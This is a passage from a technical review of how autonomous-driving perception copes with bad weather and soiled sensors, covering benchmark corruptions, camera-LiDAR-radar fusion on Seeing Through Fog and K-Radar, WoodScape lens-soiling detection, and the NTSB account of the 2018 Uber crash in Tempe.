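CMT is the most robust overall. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this partly to keeping the two sensors' features separate until late, and partly to training with one sensor's data missing at random. DeepInteraction mixes the features early and gives both sensors equal weight, so a fault in either one affects the whole system.

### Training on the test's own corruptions

The simplest defence is to add the benchmark's corruptions to the training data. Xie and colleagues did this with several detectors, then tested the approach on real night and rain scenes from nuScenes. The table gives NDS and the share of the original drop in NDS that the training recovered.

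| Test | Detector | Standard training | With corrupted images | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated snow | DETR3D | 19.1 | 38.3 | 83% |
| Simulated darkness | DETR3D | 27.9 | 36.2 | 58% |
| Cameras lost | DETR3D | 28.6 | 29.6 | 7% |
| Real night | FCOS3D | 8.5 | 12.5 | 13% |
| Real rain | FCOS3D | 32.0 | 33.0 | 15% |

As with Cityscapes-C, training on the test's own corruptions inflates the score. The benefit is much smaller in real conditions, though the comparison involves two detectors, and part of the loss at night comes from different scenes. Xie and colleagues advise against such training for anyone using the benchmark to assess robustness. A dead camera is a partial exception, because a black image looks the same in a simulation and on the road. Training and testing with missing cameras, as M-BEV does, is therefore easier to defend than training and testing with simulated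 fog.

RESBev also trains on randomly chosen corruptions, but Zhuo and colleagues rightly test seen and unseen types separately, since only the scores on unseen types are evidence of general robustness. Kong and colleagues avoid most of this problem by training on scans with random points removed rather than on any of their eight corruptions. For segmentation on KITTI data, this training and a variable voxel size together cut the mean corruption error from 100 to 96.1 per cent. Training on scans that mix parts of different scenes cut the error much more, to 86.0 per cent, and raised the clean score by 6.4 points.

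Visual foundation models, which learn from very large image collections, offer another defence. Xie and colleagues gave BEVDet the backbone of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. With careful fine-tuning, the share of NDS it kept under corruption rose only from 58.5 to 61.2 per cent. Adding the benchmark's corruptions to the training raised it to 84.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from training on those corruptions, not from CLIP.

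*RoboFusion* (2024) uses SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, in fusion detection, and *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) continues this line with RoboDistill. Both use Dong and colleagues' corruptions, which leave the training data clean. The RoboDistill paper also pretrains with different kinds of noise and tests each against different corruptions. This directly checks whether a defence works beyond the noise it was built on.

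Even if a benchmark's training data are clean, a detector can train on similar corruptions when its developer adds simulated weather from elsewhere. Robo3D, MultiCorrupt and the benchmarks by Dong and colleagues all take their LiDAR fog from Hahner and colleagues' simulator, so a detector trained with that simulator would already have seen similar fog. In real dense fog, the same training had recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

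## Seeing Through Fog: combining cameras, LiDAR and radar

Seeing Through Fog is a dataset of camera, LiDAR and radar recordings from real fog, snow and rain, also called DENSE after the research project that helped fund it. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) released it in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, along with a network that combines the sensors. Researchers can use the recordings to test whether extra sensors help on real winter roads, whereas benchmarks such as KITTI-C test sensor fusion on simulated faults.

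### The car and its recordings

Bijelic and colleagues fitted a car with two colour cameras, two roof-mounted LiDARs, a 77-gigahertz radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera. A gated camera lights the road with short laser flashes, here near-infrared at 808 nanometres, and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. Light takes about 333 billionths of a second to reach a car 50 metres away and come back. Light reflected by fog 5 metres ahead returns after only 33 billionths of a second, while the shutter is still closed, so most of the light scattered by the fog is kept out of the image. The camera varies the delay to capture several distance ranges, and software can estimate depth from the resulting images. The fog still weakens the light on its way out and back, and the images have no colour.

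Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, for two weeks in February 2019 and two in December. Of the frames they labelled, about 5,500 show clear weather, 1,000 light fog, 1,000 dense fog with visibility below about 100 metres, and 4,000 snow or rain. Because thick fog is so rare, at about 0.01 per cent of driving in North America, they used the bad-weather frames only for testing. The training and test recordings come from different places.

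They also recorded 35,000 frames in a fog chamber, with day and night lighting and visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres. In fog this thick, the LiDAR reached no further than 25 metres. At about 67 kilometres an hour, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs that whole distance to stop, without allowing for reaction time or a wet road.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Early fusion combines the sensors' data before a network processes them. In middle fusion, each sensor has its own branch of the network, and the branches exchange or merge features at intermediate layers. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately until just before the network predicts the final boxes, or combines the finished detections from each sensor.

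Suppose a camera detector and a radar detector each give a cyclist a confidence of 0.4, and both discard anything below 0.5. Combining only their final detections misses the cyclist, even though two weak signals from the same place are better evidence than either alone. Early fusion can use both signals, but it needs precise alignment, and noise from one sensor can corrupt the data from the others.

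Bijelic and colleagues exchange features at several stages, as follows:

1. A program converts the data from the colour camera, gated camera, LiDAR and radar into images from the same viewpoint. Each LiDAR point becomes a pixel with a depth, a height and an intensity. The radar doesn't measure height, so the program copies its readings over the full height of the image. Missing measurements become zeros.
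2. The program calculates the entropy of each small patch in each image, as a measure of how much information it contains.
3. Four branches compute features and exchange them at several layers. At each exchange, a learned filter turns the entropy into a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the features.
4. Detection layers predict boxes from the combined features at six scales.

With the usual minus sign, which the paper's formula omits, the entropy of a patch is

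$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of its 16 × 16 pixels that have the value *i*. If all 256 pixels have the same value, the entropy is 0. If half have the value 60 and half 100, it is 1 bit, and if every pixel has a different value, it is 8 bits. Dense fog makes camera patches more uniform, and a patch without laser echoes contains only zeros, so in both cases the entropy falls.

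The network can therefore learn to shift its reliance between sensors without training on fog. Its clear-weather data include night scenes, in which parts of the camera image carry little information. During training, the team also dropped sensors at random with a probability of 0.5 and set the entropy of the dropped sensors to zero. But entropy measures how varied a sensor's data are rather than how useful they are. Noise in a dark image raises entropy, and so can false echoes from fog, which are absent from the clear-weather training data.

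### Four sensors against one camera

The table gives AP for cars in KITTI's moderate category. All the detectors trained on clear weather only.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| LiDAR | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All four, early fusion | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
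| All four, late fusion | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All four, repeated exchange | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| All four, exchange steered by entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

In dense fog, early and late fusion, which add three sensors to the colour camera, score 9 to 10 points lower than the camera alone. The entropy-steered network beats the camera in every condition, but by only 3.2 points in dense fog, compared with 9 to 10 points elsewhere. For cars in the easy category, the camera alone is slightly ahead in dense fog, at 87.9 against 87.7. The 9.69-point improvement that the paper claims in dense fog is over early fusion, not over the camera.

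Bijelic and colleagues explain that scenes in bad weather are easier because fewer vehicles are on the road and they hide one another less, so the camera's steady scores do not show that fog is harmless. Scores can therefore be compared between detectors in the same column, but not across a row. The test also favours the camera because it scores boxes in the image and gives no credit for measuring distance, the main strength of LiDAR and radar. The radar supplied at most 100 targets per scan, so its very low scores are weak evidence about newer models. The team did not remove the added sensors one at a time, so the table does not show which of them produced the gain.

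### How fusion fails

In clear weather the sensors nearly always agree, and a network can learn to depend on that agreement. In fog, LiDAR may return points from droplets 10 metres ahead while the camera image shows an empty road there. A car further away may appear faintly in the image but return no LiDAR points. A network that requires evidence from both sensors will miss the car. Bijelic and colleagues attribute the poor results of simple fusion in fog to this loss of agreement.

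BEVFusion learned to depend on LiDAR during training, but some other fusion detectors depend on it by design. They use LiDAR to propose objects and the camera only to refine the proposals. TransFusion works this way, and Paek and Kong (2025) point out in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* that it cannot run without LiDAR.

A network trained only with all sensors working can also fail when one is missing. It may treat zeros from a failed LiDAR as empty space. Randomly dropping sensors during training reduces this risk, as it did for missing cameras in M-BEV.

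Extra sensors also help less when the same cause affects them all. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss 10 per cent of pedestrians, both miss the same pedestrian 1 per cent of the time when the misses are independent, but 10 per cent of the time when the same snow causes every miss. In *K-Radar*, Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) report that after their car had driven for five minutes in heavy snow, snow covered the front camera's lens and the surfaces of the LiDAR and radar. The camera and LiDAR lost most of their information about the road ahead, while the radar's radio waves still passed through the snow. A safety argument that multiplies the sensors' failure rates would be wrong in such weather.

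### What 4D radar adds

Conventional car radar measures distance, horizontal direction and speed. A 4D radar also measures the vertical angle, so it can help distinguish a stopped car from a bridge over the road. Paek and colleagues trained two similar radar networks, and the one trained with height information reached an AP of 47.4 for cars, compared with 40.1 for the one without it.

The K-Radar dataset contains 35,000 frames recorded in South Korea with 4D radar, two LiDARs and four stereo cameras. Most radars keep only reflections above a threshold and output a short list of points, which can discard faint objects. K-Radar instead stores the signal strength for every combination of distance, speed, horizontal angle and vertical angle, about 65 million values per frame. The radar data therefore take up 12 terabytes, compared with 0.6 terabytes for the LiDAR data, even though the radar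 covers only 107 degrees to the front.

In the original tests, which compared radar and LiDAR networks of similar structure, radar scored much higher in sleet (41.5 against 22.7) and heavy snow (44.5 against 29.7). LiDAR was slightly ahead in normal weather, at 52.3 against 49.9. Sleet froze onto the LiDAR's front surface and blocked the beams, whereas raindrops slid off. A wiper or heater might therefore recover some of the loss, and Paek and colleagues suggest fitting wipers.

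Paek and Kong later compared the sensors with a stronger LiDAR network. The table gives AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.3. Every row uses the same trained network with different sensors connected.

| Sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 40.7 | 84.4 | 41.0 | 45.9 | 66.1 | 56.5 |
| LiDAR | 73.0 | 92.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 86.0 | 54.5 |
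| LiDAR and radar | 77.7 | 95.5 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 91.0 | 65.4 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 78.3 | 93.4 | 69.4 | 64.2 | 87.3 | 57.1 |
| All three | 78.8 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 65.8 |

Radar now beats LiDAR only in heavy snow, and by just 2 points, so its large lead in the first study was partly due to a weak LiDAR network. In every condition, combining the two is better than using either alone.

The high scores in fog come from easier scenes. In *L4DR*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2024) reason that weather hardly affects radar, so differences in its scores mainly show how difficult the scenes are. They also found that K-Radar's bad-weather scenes have a larger share of labelled objects close to the car. The dataset has only about six minutes each of fog and heavy snow, so a few vehicles that stay in view for many frames can strongly affect the result.

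### Radar's weaknesses

K-Radar's radar has a horizontal resolution of 1 degree, compared with 0.18 degrees for its LiDARs. At 50 metres, these angles correspond to 87 and 16 centimetres. A pedestrian at that distance is narrower than a single radar cell and can merge with a parked car beside them. Radar scores also fall by a larger proportion when predicted boxes must be more accurate. In Paek and Kong's tests across all weather conditions, raising the IoU threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the AP for cars from 47.3 to 20.4 with radar and from 73.0 to 41.1 with LiDAR.

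Huang and colleagues found that combining LiDAR and radar data early let false radar points contaminate the LiDAR features. Their L4DR network therefore estimates whether each radar point belongs to an object and discards the unlikely ones before fusion. At the setting they chose for testing, this removes about 95 per cent of the noise but also 22 per cent of the points on real objects. A stricter setting removes more noise but worsens detection because it discards too many real points.

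Pedestrians are particularly difficult. On View-of-Delft, a Dutch daytime dataset, the PointPillars network scores 31.0 for pedestrians with radar alone and 55.6 with LiDAR alone. L4DR combines the two sensors and reaches 66.2. Radar therefore helps detect pedestrians when LiDAR is working, but the radar-only score suggests that relying on it to find people after LiDAR has failed would be risky.

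### Fusion that adjusts to the sensors it has

Paek and Kong's network converts each sensor's data into a map of the ground and translates the maps into a common form. It calculates how much weight to give each sensor for every small patch of ground. It is trained on all seven combinations of camera, LiDAR and radar, from single sensors to all three, so it can work with whichever sensors are still available.

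This flexibility prevents accuracy from collapsing but cannot replace lost information. A damaged camera lowered the overall AP for cars only from 79.3 to 77.6, while a damaged LiDAR lowered it to 58.9. The network already depended little on its camera, since the camera alone scored 14.8. Paek and Kong acknowledge that training the camera's part of the network only in normal and overcast weather limits the results.

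Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, address a related problem. When they added a camera to two LiDAR-radar networks, detection improved in normal weather but hardly at all in bad weather, and sometimes it got worse. Snow or rain may cover only part of a lens, so a single weight for the whole camera would discard the clear part along with the rest. Their network estimates a reliability *R* between 0 and 1 for each position in the image and scales the features *F* there:

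$$F' = F\,\big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)R\big)$$

With α = 0.2, features from a completely obscured area keep 20 per cent of their strength, and those from an area with a reliability of 0.5 keep 60 per cent. To train the reliability estimate, the team labelled whole recordings as clean, fully obscured or mixed. The network learned from the clean and fully obscured recordings how well image features should match LiDAR-radar features, then used the match to estimate the reliability of individual areas in the mixed images. The method improved 3D AP by up to 7.4 points over the networks without a camera. Unlike Bijelic and colleagues' network, it needs examples of bad weather for training.

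Other networks adjust to the conditions. *CAFuser* (2024) trains with a written description of the weather in each scene and drops each sensor 20 per cent of the time, while *DGFusion* (2025) uses estimated depth to guide fusion. Both segment real scenes from *MUSES* (2024), which includes data from other sensors that can provide information about areas unreadable in the camera image.

In *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to repair the camera and LiDAR data before fusing them. Their program, DiffFusion, restores the camera image with a diffusion model and finds objects in it. Another network then fills in missing LiDAR points inside each object's box. They trained the system on KITTI and tested it without further training on 442 foggy frames from Seeing Through Fog.

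| Detector | KITTI, clear | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND (LiDAR) | 81.6 | 30.5 |
| PV-RCNN (LiDAR) | 84.4 | 13.8 |
| Focals Conv (camera and LiDAR) | 85.9 | 4.3 |
| DiffFusion (camera and LiDAR) | 85.1 | 31.9 |

DiffFusion avoids the near-total failure of Focals Conv, the fusion detector it builds on, but beats the best LiDAR-only detector by only 1.4 points. The change of sensors and countries probably accounts for part of every detector's drop. In Hahner and colleagues' tests, SECOND trained on clear-weather scans from the same dataset and scored 43.0 in its dense fog. The test frames may differ, but the comparison suggests that training on clear recordings from the car's own sensors can help more than restoration.

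The restored points also depend on what the camera detects, so they are not independent evidence. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the program adds no points there, and if it detects something that does not exist, the program adds points that seem to confirm the mistake. DiffFusion processes 4.3 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, less than half the LiDAR's scan rate.

### The gain from an added sensor, by condition

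*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful test on pedestrians in Seeing Through Fog. Its network combines a colour camera, gated camera, LiDAR and radar, and gives more weight to LiDAR nearby and to radar further away. The table compares its pedestrian AP with that of the best camera-LiDAR network at each distance.

| Condition | Distance | Best camera-LiDAR network | SAMFusion |
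|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–30 m | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| Fog | 30–50 m | 58.4 | 67.0 |
| Fog | 50–80 m | 17.1 | 34.3 |
| Snow | 0–30 m | 76.2 | 87.4 |
| Snow | 30–50 m | 66.8 | 80.5 |
| Snow | 50–80 m | 25.8 | 41.5 |

In fog, the extra sensors help most with distant pedestrians. SAMFusion doubles the score for pedestrians beyond 50 metres to 34.3, which is still low for a test that accepts a box at an IoU of only 0.1. Part of the improvement comes from the network's design. By day, with the same four sensors in every version, changing only the fusion method raised the score for distant pedestrians from 28.9 to 40.2. For distant cars in fog, SAMFusion gains less than a point. Palladin and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark ignoring cars with fewer than five laser points, which are the cars the other sensors would help most to find. K-Radar also shows only a small benefit for cars in fog.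 Adding radar to LiDAR raises the score by 2.6 points, and adding the camera as well lowers it by 1.8.

The evidence for radar is strongest in snow. On K-Radar, adding radar to LiDAR gains 9.5 points in sleet and 10.9 in heavy snow, about twice the 4.7 points it gains in normal weather. SAMFusion also has a large advantage in snow at every distance, but its comparison doesn't separate radar's contribution from the gated camera's.

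The evidence for rain is more limited. On K-Radar, adding radar to LiDAR raises the score for cars in rain by 6.7 points, and adding the camera raises it by another 1.9. No combination of sensors scores above 8.4 for buses and trucks in rain, perhaps because the test set contains few of them. Bijelic and colleagues pool rain with snow, so their result doesn't show how much combining sensors helps in rain alone.

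At night, the gated camera matters more than radar. Palladin and colleagues changed the set of sensors and measured AP for pedestrians between 50 and 80 metres away:

| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera and LiDAR | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| Colour camera, LiDAR and radar | 35.0 | 21.0 |
| Gated camera, LiDAR and radar | 32.2 | 24.4 |
| All four | 35.6 | 26.9 |

Adding radar to the colour camera and LiDAR gains 6.5 points by day but almost nothing at night. Adding the gated camera to all three gains 5.9 points at night and less than 1 by day. The gated camera supplies its own light, whereas the colour camera depends on headlamps and street lighting. A car with a colour camera, LiDAR and radar can therefore still detect distant pedestrians poorly in the dark.

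## WoodScape: dirt and water on camera lenses

*WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) is a driving dataset from the car-parts supplier Valeo, recorded with four fisheye cameras at the front, rear and sides of a car. It includes 5,000 images labelled for soiling, which means mud, dust, water or ice on the lens. Each camera covers 190 degrees and is used mainly for parking and slow driving. The cameras are mounted outside the car, where tyres throw mud and water at them, whereas a normal front camera sits behind the windscreen.

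### Why dirt on a lens differs from bad weather

Mud on a lens blocks near and distant objects alike, whereas fog hides distant objects more. The mud is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft-edged smudge. It stays in the same part of the image while the street moves past, although water drops may creep. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Get Dirty*, point out that software can use this lack of movement to recognise dirt, and that a car can remove dirt by washing its lens, which it cannot do with fog.

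The light that forms an image enters through the lens's pupil, an opening perhaps a millimetre wide in a small camera. To hide an object completely, dirt has to block the paths from every part of the object to every part of the pupil. It therefore needs a width of about

$$s = p + \frac{w\,d}{Z}$$

where *p* is the width of the pupil, *d* the distance from the dirt to the pupil, *w* the width of the object and *Z* its distance. Suppose the pupil is 1 millimetre wide, the dirt is 10 millimetres in front of it, and a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall stands 10 metres away. The dirt has to be only 1.5 millimetres wide and 2.7 millimetres high to hide the whole person. A speck smaller than the pupil lets light pass around it and only dims or blurs the scene.

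A spot of mud 3 millimetres across hides an area 2 metres wide at that distance. A pedestrian crossing that area at walking pace disappears completely for about a second. A pedestrian on a collision course with the car can stay hidden for longer. If both keep a constant speed and direction, the pedestrian stays at the same angle from the car, so the mud keeps covering them until they are close enough to look larger than the spot.

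### Collecting and labelling dirty images

Waiting for enough lenses to get dirty by chance was impractical, so Valeo's researchers put mud, water or detergent foam on the lens, drove for a while and repeated the process. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of 76,448 images, collected by keeping every tenth frame of short videos, of which slightly under half were clean.

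Annotators drew rough polygons around the soiled areas. They labelled an area opaque if nobody could tell what was behind it, and transparent if it was blurred or distorted but the colours of the scene still came through. The label depends on what remains visible, not on the substance, so a water drop can be opaque. The public images also have a semi-transparent class, for soiling that makes objects harder to recognise than transparent soiling does.

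In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found serious problems in the 5,000 public images. The images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the original split puts frames from the same run in both the training and the test set. A network can therefore score well by recognising a pattern of dirt it has already seen. Beránek and colleagues also counted 685 images with clear labelling errors, 519 with ambiguous labels and 1,375 where annotators had applied the classes inconsistently, together about half the dataset.

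### Finding the dirt tile by tile

*SoilingNet* divides the image into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and classifies each one, because a car can decide whether to wash the lens without knowing the exact outline of a mud splash. *SoildNet* (2019) uses the same tile size, which divides a 1280 by 768 image into 240 tiles, and labels each tile with the class that covers most of it. To save computing power, *SoilingNet* adds the classifier to a network that already detects objects and segments the scene, so all three tasks share the same image features.

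The classifier found about 99 per cent of the soiled tiles on every camera. Its precision was only 59 per cent on the front camera and 71 per cent on the right one, so roughly three or four in ten alarms on those cameras were false. Each false alarm can waste washing water, which comes from a small tank that needs regular refilling.

Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, divide each image into 16 large tiles and estimate how much of each tile every class covers. In their example, a tile scores 47 per cent for clean, 5 for transparent, 13 for semi-transparent and 35 for opaque. A classifier that picks the highest score calls this tile clean, although the three kinds of soiling total 53 per cent. Their coverage estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points per class. They also tested ordinary classification on the same 16 tiles. The table shows the percentage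 of tiles of each true class that received each label.

| True class | Labelled clean | Transparent | Semi-transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Transparent | 1 | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Semi-transparent | 1 | 12 | 70 | 17 |
| Opaque | 1 | 2 | 9 | 89 |

The network misclassifies some kinds of soiling as others, as the annotators did, but labels fewer than 1 per cent of soiled tiles as clean. It labels 9 per cent of clean tiles as soiled. Das and colleagues found that it often classified clouds and sun glare as opaque dirt.

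False alarms would be a bigger problem on the road than in this test, where a third of the tiles were soiled. If only 1 tile in 100 is dirty in ordinary driving, then out of 10,000 tiles the network would flag nearly all of the 100 dirty ones and about 890 of the 9,900 clean ones, so nine out of ten alarms would be false. Waiting until the same tiles have been flagged for several seconds should remove many false alarms, because clouds and glare move through the image as the car turns, while dirt stays in place.

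Beránek and colleagues instead classified every pixel and reached an accuracy of 94.0 per cent on their own, cleaner split. They compare this with 87.4 per cent for TiledSoilingNet and conclude that labelling pixels works better. The comparison is not valid, because they took "4×4" to be the size of a tile in pixels when it is the number of tiles in an image. The two networks were also trained and tested on different images, and Beránek and colleagues did not correct the labels in their test set.

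### What soiling costs a segmentation network

To compare the same scenes with and without dirt, the *Let's Get Dirty* team generated the dirt by computer. One network repaints a clean image as a soiled one, and another marks where the dirt is. The program then combines the two images:

$$\hat I = (1-m)\,I + m\,I_s$$

Here *I* is the clean image, $I_s$ is the repainted one, and *m* is 0 where the lens is clean and 1 where it is covered. Blurring *m* gives the dirt soft edges, and the rest of the image stays unchanged.

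They trained one DeepLabv3+ on clean images and another on soiled ones, then scored both by mIoU.

| Training images | WoodScape, clean | WoodScape, soiled | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, soiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.6 | 34.8 | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Soiled | 52.1 | 48.2 | 35.5 | 38.0 |

On WoodScape, the network trained on clean images loses 21.8 points on soiled images, nearly two fifths of its score. Training on soiled images recovers 13.4 of these points but lowers the score on clean images by 4.5. The Cityscapes results are weaker evidence, since the network scores 38.1 on clean images, less than half of what good networks reach. The paper also doesn't make clear how pixels behind opaque dirt are scored, so some of the loss may come from areas that nobody could have identified.

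Generated dirt is also useful for training the soiling detector. Adding 8,000 generated images to 8,000 real ones raised the detector's score on real soiled images from 74 to 92 per cent, while ordinary changes such as flipping images and adjusting contrast raised it only to 78 per cent. A detector trained only on generated images scored 47 per cent.

The effect on object detection depends on what covers the lens. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, tested a car camera with built-in object detection. Most coatings barely changed the distance at which the camera first detected a vehicle ahead. Behind a sheet coated with shellac, which distorts the view, it failed to detect the vehicle in nine trials.

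### Dirty covers on LiDAR and radar

A LiDAR pulse passes through the sensor's cover twice, going out and coming back, so a film of dirt that lets through 30 per cent of the light each time leaves only 9 per cent of the echo. This helps explain why an even layer of dust could cut a scanner's range by three quarters in tests that Zhang and colleagues cite.

Thick mud blocks a LiDAR sensor almost completely. In *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, researchers drove through muddy puddles in Nevada, and after one day a front LiDAR detected almost nothing. When they reproduced the mud on a test sensor, the intensity of the echoes from a target fell by up to 95.1 per cent and the number of points by up to 99.9 per cent.

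Water can be as harmful as mud. *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* describes earlier experiments in which tiny dew droplets blinded a LiDAR completely, while larger drops reduced the number of points on the target. A water-repellent coating changes the size and shape of the drops, so the choice of cover material matters. Ice caused the LiDAR failures in sleet that Paek and colleagues recorded for K-Radar.

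Stowe and colleagues focused on damage that builds up over years. In their early tests with stationary targets, LiDAR received usable echoes through a salt-coated cover in only one case. A 128-beam LiDAR received 2,050 points from a car 13 metres away, but only 62 after the cover was sandblasted to imitate heavy scratches and pitting, which washing would not repair.

Thin films affect radar less than cameras, but some materials still interfere with it. One short-range radar returned significantly fewer points behind epoxy, spruce needles, or body filler and mesh simulating a bad bumper repair. Results varied between radar models, and the heaviest layer of filler sometimes gave more detections than a lighter one. Coatings generally changed radar signal strength more than the vehicle's measured position.

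The same team then placed coated sheets in front of the radars of three production cars and drove them at a stationary dummy car at 40 kilometres an hour. Two of the cars warned and braked every time. The third did not warn or brake with 6 of the 14 coatings, although its camera was clean. In a repeat test with the heaviest steel-reinforced epoxy, that car displayed a fault only after about 15 minutes, long enough to drive 10 kilometres at the test speed. The tests show that a car can lose emergency braking well before its driver finds out, but because they took place on a track, they do not show how often blocked sensors contribute to crashes.

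### Washing, ignoring or stopping

Valeo's system, described in *SoilingNet*, sprays warm water to clear ice from the lens. Some systems add an air blower to remove the remaining drops. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes an automated cleaning system with heating elements that keeps the sensors of its driverless cars clear "without needing to pull over". Waymo gives no figures for how quickly the system works or how much dirt it leaves, so its description does not show that cleaning succeeds in every kind of weather.

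Cleaning can also be too slow. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), a vehicle close in front sprayed the windscreen so constantly that an active cleaning system could not keep the view clear. Only a LiDAR whose whole housing spins stayed free of drops, because the rotation threw them off. The radar tracked the vehicle ahead throughout. Increasing the distance to that vehicle would therefore help more than stronger cleaning.

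If dirt remains, the car can reduce its confidence in the soiled tiles and keep using the others. *SoilingNet* warns that a dirty area may also affect results elsewhere in the image, because a neural network combines information from across the image, and that nobody had studied this effect. The planner also has to treat the hidden area as unknown, because if it assumes that areas without detections are empty, disregarding the soiled tiles has the same effect as not noticing the dirt.

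Whether the car has to stop depends on its level of automation and on where the dirt is. A level 2 system can warn the driver and switch itself off, which is the approach several manufacturers described to Stowe and colleagues. A level 4 car has to restore its view, cover the area with another sensor, or slow down and stop. A blocked rear camera matters little when the car is driving forward on an empty road, but it should prevent the car from reversing.

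### Why a repaired image can be unsafe

Restoration tries to remove the dirt from the image with software. A thin film or a clear drop lets some light from the scene reach the camera, which gives the program real information to work with. Opaque mud blocks that light, so the program can only fill the area with something plausible, which is called inpainting. *SoilingNet* describes a network trained to do this and reports that the task was much harder than adding dirt, because the new content has to blend into its surroundings.

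Painted-in content can blend seamlessly with the rest of an image whether or not it is accurate. Suppose mud on the lens hides a stretch of road, and a pedestrian is behind it in 1 of every 1,000 images. A program that always paints empty road there is right 99.9 per cent of the time and produces convincing pictures, but it leaves out every pedestrian behind the mud. Training encourages this because empty road is nearly always the best guess.

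Segmentation networks can also guess what is behind the dirt, without repainting the image. In *Let's Get Dirty*, a network trained with the true labels behind the dirt learned to label hidden areas too, but the paper describes the results as less reliable than those from clean images and prone to overfitting. Part of the higher score on soiled images may therefore come from good guesses about roads and buildings, which don't help find a person.

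Earlier frames and neighbouring cameras can supply real information about a hidden area, as they can when a whole camera fails. But earlier frames cannot show a child who has since stepped into the area. Soiling-detection software can also classify a restored image as clean, so the car needs to run the soiling check on the original image and pass the location of the dirt to the planner.

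## The Tempe crash and pedestrian braking at night

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The road was dry, the street lamps were on, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

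The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and its LiDAR detected her 0.4 seconds later. The crash is therefore evidence more of problems with classification, prediction and system design than of a sensor failing in the dark.

### From detection to impact

The car carried a roof-mounted LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 72 kilometres an hour (45 mph), the speed limit on that road. The table shows the labels its software gave Herzberg and the paths it predicted for her.

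| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
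| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of its class. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded those positions. One second of tracking is enough to show that someone walking at 1.4 metres a second is crossing. A single position contains no information about movement, so after each change Herzberg appeared to be standing still.

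The software also assigned the wrong goals. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane, and it assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". If it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously, it could have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people.

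### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that this was no longer possible and that avoiding her would take harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum allowed deceleration.

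Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no sound alerted her. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres an hour.

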